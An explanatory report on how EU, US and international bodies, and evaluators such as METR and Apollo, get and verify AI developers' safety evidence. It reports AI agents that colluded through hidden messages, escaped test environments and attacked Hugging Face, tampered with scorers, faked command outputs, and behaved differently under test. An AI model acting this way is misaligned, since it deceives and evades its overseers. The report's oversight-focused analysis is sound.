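Pesticide regulators can insist on a dossier because no company may sell a pesticide without their approval. In the European Union and the United States, AI developers need no comparable approval to release a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. Public bodies therefore have to ask for evidence, wait for the reports that some laws now require, or accept what companies offer.

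### What an AI developer holds

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it helps with dangerous biology. The developer keeps the scores and the transcripts, which record what the testers asked and how the model replied. It also holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model.

| Evidence | What a panel could learn from it | Main reasons for secrecy |
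|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and transcripts | What the model can do, and how hard the testers tried | Danger if published; some commercial value |
| Training data | What the model learned from, and whether the developer had the right to use it | Commercial; personal data |
| Training methods | Where the model's abilities come from | Commercial |
| Computing used | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold | Commercial |
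| Safety measures | How well the developer blocks misuse and theft | Danger if published |
| Incident records | What has already gone wrong | Danger until someone repairs the weakness; personal data |
| Model weights | Anything that direct tests of the model can show | Commercial; danger if published |

Only the commercial reasons for secrecy fit the definition of confidential business information. Governments could publish pesticide studies and ban rivals from copying them because the main risk was unfair competition, which a payment can compensate for. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus more infectious is dangerous whoever reads it, and no payment can undo the harm.

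A score alone can mislead a panel. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, while one who allows ten attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. The panel needs to know how many attempts the testers allowed and what tools they gave the model, just as readers of the rat studies needed the methods section. Besides concerns about rivals and danger, developers have another reason to keep the test questions secret. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores would then mean little.

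The amount of computing used to train a model can be commercially sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate what the developer spent. It also decides which rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", or risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's main AI safety law starts at 10²⁶. A company that ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would have used about 6.2 × 10²⁵. The model would cross the European threshold but not the Californian one, and officials could check this only if they knew the number of chips, their average speed and the length of the run.

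Companies can also cite security risks to withhold information that would be safe to publish. If a developer blacks out a page, saying it would help attackers, outsiders can't tell whether the page describes a way around the safety filter or records that the filter failed in 30% of tests. The failure rate could often be published even though the method should stay secret. Similarly, a developer that keeps its training data sources secret may be worried about copyright lawsuits rather than competitors.

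### Documents and model access under the EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models (the companies that develop these models and put them on the market) took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had already tested Mythos directly.

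Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, where the data came from and how much computing they used, but they have to publish only a summary of the training content. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the provider must supply it. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

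The Commission's AI Office may also test a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask to use a model as a customer would, to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, or to see its weights and the computers that host it. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access if the purpose of the test justifies it. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

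The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them well, or fix only the weaknesses the evaluators had found. The secrecy rules in the chemical treaties mainly protect the inspected company, but in AI evaluations the evaluators also need to keep their tests secret.

A company that refuses a demand can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

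Whether the Commission can use these powers well also depends on its staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Who decides what stays secret in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 adds that they should also protect the effective working of the Act, along with public and national security. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality arrangements that give adequate protection. It does not mention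 sharing with an international panel.

The July 2026 regulation sets more detailed rules for cases that could end in a fine. The Commission may tell a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim document by document, and supply a non-confidential version with a short description of every redaction. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

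The Commission can also overrule a justified confidentiality claim if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first tell the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The regulation doesn't list any information that can never be confidential, so it has no equivalent of the Stockholm rule on health and safety or the Aarhus rule on emissions. A campaigner who wanted a model's biology test results would have to persuade officials, case by case, that the public interest outweighed the company's.

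The accused company has a right to know the case against it, but some of the evidence may come from others. Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of weak safety testing and relies partly on a rival's documents about what good testing looks like. The developer's own staff would see those documents with the secrets removed. The outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hired could normally read the full versions once the Commission had their names and they had accepted its terms. The Commission may give them electronic access or require them to read the documents at its offices.

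The arrangement resembles the one in the Airbus and Boeing disputes. Under the regulation, an adviser who goes to work for the accused company or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. Further draft rules, published by October 2026, also give companies access to the file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

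These reading rights belong only to a company facing a possible fine. Researchers, other developers and foreign governments have no equivalent.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and warn it of dangerous models. It is the closest existing counterpart to a treaty's technical panel that can obtain company files, although it serves only the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

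The panel can't demand anything from a company. The rapporteur, the member responsible for a particular task, must first win the support of at least a third of the panel before the request goes to the AI Office. According to Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, an online copy of the rule, the rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office weighs that need against the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request under its own powers.

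The answer goes only to the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, through a secure system. Before reading it, they must declare what they will use it for and how they will protect it. The AI Office may refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

On a full panel of 60, the rapporteur would need 20 supporters, none of whom had yet seen the information, and only three people would read the reply. A qualified alert, a formal warning about a model, needs a simple majority of 31 votes. If an alert based on company files passed with 31 votes, at least 28 of the members voting for it would not have read them. The Stockholm committee lets all its members read a confidential file. Three readers are less likely to leak than 60, but ten would keep a company's secrets safe enough and be more likely to catch a misreading.

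The panel must publish its members' names, CVs and declarations of interest. It also publishes its opinions, except where doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

### Reports under the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

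Companies that signed the safety chapter promise to send the AI Office two main documents for their most capable models. The first is a framework describing how they assess and limit serious risks. The second is a model report, due by the time the model goes on the market, which explains what the company tested, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives both without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies publish summaries where these are needed to deal with systemic risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safety measures.

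The model report must also include at least five random transcripts or other samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples give officials some way to check the company's interpretation of its own tests. If a model behaved dangerously in 25 of 500 test runs, five random samples would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of those runs, and 50 would have about a 93% chance. The minimum is too small to catch rare behaviour reliably. The company also draws the samples, so the AI Office would have to trust that they were chosen at random.

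The samples also come only from evaluations that the company reports. Since 2021, pesticide companies have had to notify EFSA of a study before it begins, but AI developers don't have to notify the AI Office in this way. A developer that ran ten evaluations and described seven would break its promise to report fully, but officials might not be able to tell.

### The first requests, August to November 2026

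The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that the Commission had confirmed they included developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright law.

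It is not entirely clear what would have happened to a company that ignored the letter. Article 91 obliges providers to answer, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that ignoring a request could bring the full fine. Euractiv, however, reported that the Commission would first send a second request, and that a company would risk a fine only if it failed to answer that one. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term EU law often uses for requests that a company may decline. The text of Article 91 supports the stricter reading, since it mentions no second request, but the Commission may still send a reminder before it fines anyone.

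The companies replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By then the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had reported incidents in which AI agents, programs that act on their own to complete a task, escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

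Virkkunen said the two companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked complete information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had happened in Europe. She admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

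Pesticide regulators faced a simpler version of this problem. A company that omitted a study from its dossier knew, or could have found out, that the study existed, so officials could solve the problem by requiring the company to list its studies. An AI developer can't report an escape it has not noticed. Stronger powers to demand information won't help in such cases unless the developer also has to monitor its agents closely, and a regulator would need to inspect the monitoring as well as the reports.

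When a company builds a product on its own model, the AI Office may visit its premises and interview people as well as send written questions, according to Mondaq. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain to the AI Office, which gives officials a source of information that the model's developer does not control.

### Redaction and reporting in American law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has since created a general duty to hand over safety evidence. Some states have written their own rules.

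California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an independent audit.

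The company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to send it to the state. The attorney general could try to obtain the text in an investigation. Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was justified.

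California receives some information from AI companies that the public does not see. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. California's public records law does not apply to either kind of report. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' identities removed. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

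The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's emergency services read a developer's full safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's approach. The revised act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

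The original New York rule is better, because a company that expects an official to read the hidden passages has less reason to hide embarrassing ones. The main argument against it is that every extra copy of a safety plan is another one hackers could steal. That risk is real, but the official could read the plan on the company's premises, as inspectors do with the most sensitive papers at chemical plants.

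On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives American officials and foreign governments no legal right to see the auditor's findings.

### International panels and company secrets

A UN General Assembly resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and disclose their conflicts of interest. They bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report that informs governments without prescribing policy. The resolution called for the panel to present its findings at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution gives the panel no power to request company documents and no procedure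 for receiving them in confidence.

The International AI Safety Report also relies on published evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the support of over 30 countries and several international organisations, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The report acknowledges that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. It can cover a dangerous ability only if a developer or an outside tester has chosen to publish something about it.

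This makes the two bodies weaker than the Stockholm committee, which also cannot compel disclosure but has rules that let companies trust it with confidential information. A developer that wanted to show the UN panel its full test results would have to negotiate the terms from scratch. One advantage of the panel's dependence on published work is that any reader can check the sources behind its conclusions.

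Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, yet it tested Mythos before any EU body could. Companies may cooperate with a technically strong institute because they find its tests useful or trust it to keep secrets. They can also stop when the results become inconvenient, and the institute could do little about it.

| Body | Who marks information as secret | What must be public | Who may read the rest | What it may publish | If a company refuses |
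|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The company, but the Commission can overrule it | Summary of training content | Officials, appointed experts, and outside advisers of an accused company | Decisions without business secrets | Fines, tests of the model, limits on its sale |
| EU scientific panel | As for the Commission | No company documents | The rapporteur and contributors | Opinions without confidential details | It can only ask the Commission to act |
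| California | The company | Risk framework and model reports, with redactions | State officials read incident reports and internal risk summaries, but not the redacted text | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UN scientific panel | No rule | No company documents | No procedure for access | Reports on existing research | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | No rule | No company documents | No procedure for access | Reports on published evidence | Nothing |

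The Commission has by far the strongest powers in the table, but a developer can largely avoid them by never offering a model in the EU, just as Monsanto could have kept a study secret by selling its pesticide only abroad. The Commission may therefore be unable to request information about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, even if the model is more capable than anything on sale. California's rule on internal use covers some of these models, but the state receives only the company's summary of the risks.

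## Checking AI companies' evidence without publishing it, 2023 to 2026

When no law gives officials access to a model, outsiders learn about it only if the developer gives them access. Until recently, most of them tested a finished or nearly finished model from the outside, shortly before its release. OpenAI, replying to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), named government institutes in Britain and the United States and three private groups that had tested its model o3, including early versions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described such tests as a way to confirm companies' safety claims "where appropriate". During 2026, companies also let a few outsiders read their internal records.

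### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do and how they behave. In late July 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the agents that had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

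OpenAI had given the agents a series of hacking exercises, each in isolation from the others. Some exercises were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

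The investigators read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped plan an attack without taking part. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some duplicates, from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board.

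METR then tested whether the collection was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so it estimated that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

OpenAI controlled much else about the investigation. The investigators could not search its systems and had to ask for data. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. METR's remit excluded this earlier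 and later activity, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had argued a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The narrow scope left out whether the attack was part of a pattern. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's report cannot be used to check that figure.

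OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. Its report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore have an assurance from METR, which saw the removed passages. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings.

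The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the agents made errors and often interpreted the attackers' actions charitably. It did not catch them lying but doubted it would have noticed if they had.

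### Why a score needs a transcript

The agents in the July exercises had worked out how to generate the code that proved success without completing the exercise. They hesitated to use it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed, and a table of scores would have recorded successful hacks that never took place.

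Cheating can also change a published measurement by a large factor. METR's best-known figure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, fails 40, and passes 20 by tampering with the scorer.

| How the tester counts the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate |
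|---|---|
| As failures | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 80, or 50% |
| As successes | 60 of 100, or 60% |

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Whether a task falls within the model's time horizon can therefore depend on the tester's choice. METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger numbers are rough at best.

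Someone who wants to know what the model can do honestly needs the lowest figure, while someone worried about what it might achieve by any means may care more about the others. A company that published only one figure without explaining its method could mislead readers without stating anything false. A panel would need the transcripts to find out, because tampered and honest results look the same in the scores.

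Transcripts have weaknesses too. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All the cases it noticed were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The problem is likely to grow, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

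### Reviews of unredacted risk reports

A company can also show an outsider its full argument that a model is safe and publish a shorter version. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage, in which its models act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version gave a fair picture. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

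METR (2026) also reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case and the redactions before giving METR's own assessment. METR found that Anthropic's report generally represented the evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further.

For another Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR read five passages that the public could not. It also received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence.

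The method also works with several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what METR could disclose. Because the competitors took part together, METR could compare them without showing one company's secrets to another.

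The redactions mattered most in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team worked on the assessment for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

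Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious. An honest reviewer's summary is nearly as good as the evidence when the evidence clearly supports one conclusion, but when experts could reasonably disagree, the public gets only one team's interpretation. Similarly, when a pesticide study is sealed, the public gets only the laboratory's conclusion.

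The published numbers give some idea of how wide the disagreement could be. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

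Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his two reasons in full. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The second reason is plausible, but the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead as well as public safety, and outsiders cannot separate the two. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

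In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic could suppress METR's criticism, it would probably have removed that finding.

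### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators were to follow a model's development from inside the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. The facts still support the argument, because most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. Apollo also points out that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

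Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A consulting firm that sells its partner's products has more to lose from a damning report than a non-profit that covers its own costs.

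In October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people with an employee's access would also have an employee's volume of documents to read. METR's November report on Anthropic did not come out of the pledge; McCandlish said that work on it was separate and had begun well before.

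In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

On 16 November the company announced agreements with four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

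- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
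- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

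According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more favourable. He calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

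By the end of November, OpenAI's assessors had not reported, and neither Accenture nor METR appears to have published findings from its embedded work at Anthropic. The pledges had led to access and contracts but had produced little that a government could use as evidence.

### Who controls the published text

Anyone relying on these assessments needs to know what the company could remove and whether the assessors could tell readers about it.

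| Assessment | What the company could change | What the assessors could disclose about the changes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | It could remove any non-public information | The terms of the work, and whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | It could remove any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended on the missing material |
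| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | It may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also allows its evaluators to publish what OpenAI employees tell them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

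A company can also influence when findings appear. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it does not make it safer to publish a finding that the company had ignored its own warnings.

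Most developers publish far less than METR and Apollo have been able to read. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before, partly because its researchers had made the criteria harder. In 2025, other researchers scored companies on the voluntary commitments those companies had made to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have poor security, or good security that it would not describe.

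### Fixing results in advance with a hash

All these reviews depend on people the company has admitted. Some techniques let an outsider check a specific claim about secret evidence without reading all of it.

The simplest method uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that produce the same string.

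Suppose a developer has tested a model in 40 ways and does not yet want to disclose the results.

1. It lists the results in a file, one line per test, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash and files those 64 characters with a panel in March. The panel learns nothing about the results.
3. In June the panel asks for the evidence. The developer hands over the file, and the panel calculates the hash again and compares it with the one from March.

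Line 17 records that the model gave dangerous answers in 30 of 100 attempts. If the developer changes the 30 to a 3 before June, the two hashes will not match, so the panel will know that the file has changed, though not which line or by how much. The developer has therefore committed itself to all 40 results before anyone has read them.

The random number prevents guessing. If each line recorded only a pass or a fail, without the random number, the file could have about 1.1 trillion versions. Someone with a computer that tried a billion a second would find the right one in less than 20 minutes and learn every result.

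A refinement lets the developer reveal one result and keep the other 39 secret. The developer hashes each line with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It files only that hash. To reveal line 17, it gives the panel the line, its random number and six of the intermediate hashes, from which the panel can recalculate the filed hash.

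The panel can then choose lines at random and repeat those tests. If the developer had invented four of the 40 results, a panel that repeated ten tests would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one invented result. The hash alone would not expose them, because it shows only that the figures have not changed since March. A developer could also file hashes for two versions of the results and later reveal the more favorable version, so the panel should accept only one hash for each set of tests.

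A laptop can hash a results file in a fraction of a second. Security researchers have long used hashes to prove they had found a flaw before they could safely describe it.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot normally read it. The developer loads its model into this area and the panel loads its questions. A program that both sides have agreed on runs the test and releases only the agreed result, so the developer never sees the questions and the panel never sees the model's weights.

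OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has piloted a way to check AI companies' evidence without publishing it, working with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The pilot showed that the steps worked together but did not test whether a company would trust them with its best model.

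The extra computing time is modest. In benchmarks of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, the slowdown was below 7% for typical requests to a language model. Preparation is probably a bigger burden, because both sides have to inspect the agreed program line by line to be sure it leaks nothing.

The hardware protects the test but cannot improve it. If the agreed program releases only a score, the panel again faces the problem of GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons. The program could also release the number of attempts and some randomly chosen transcripts, but the developer would have to agree to this beforehand. The sealed area also does not guarantee that the developer has loaded the model it actually uses.

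### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a panel in another country check that the sealed area exists and contains the agreed program. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor. When the program starts, the processor hashes the program and signs the hash with the key. The panel checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If the developer had altered the program to discard bad answers, the hashes would differ.

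The signed statement can also include a hash of the model's weights. An inspector could later hash the model running in the company's data centre to tell whether it was the one the panel had tested. Without that inspection, the company could submit a harmless model and use a different one.

A valid signature shows only that the approved program started on genuine hardware, and that program may still contain a mistake. The panel must also trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which recovered such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It also let them forge the statements that Nvidia's secure mode relies on.

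The attack requires physical access to the machine. That reassures a bank that rents a server from a reputable cloud company, but an AI developer under review usually owns or controls the machine. The panel would be safer if the test ran in a neutral building, but the developer would then have to trust the people who guarded its weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

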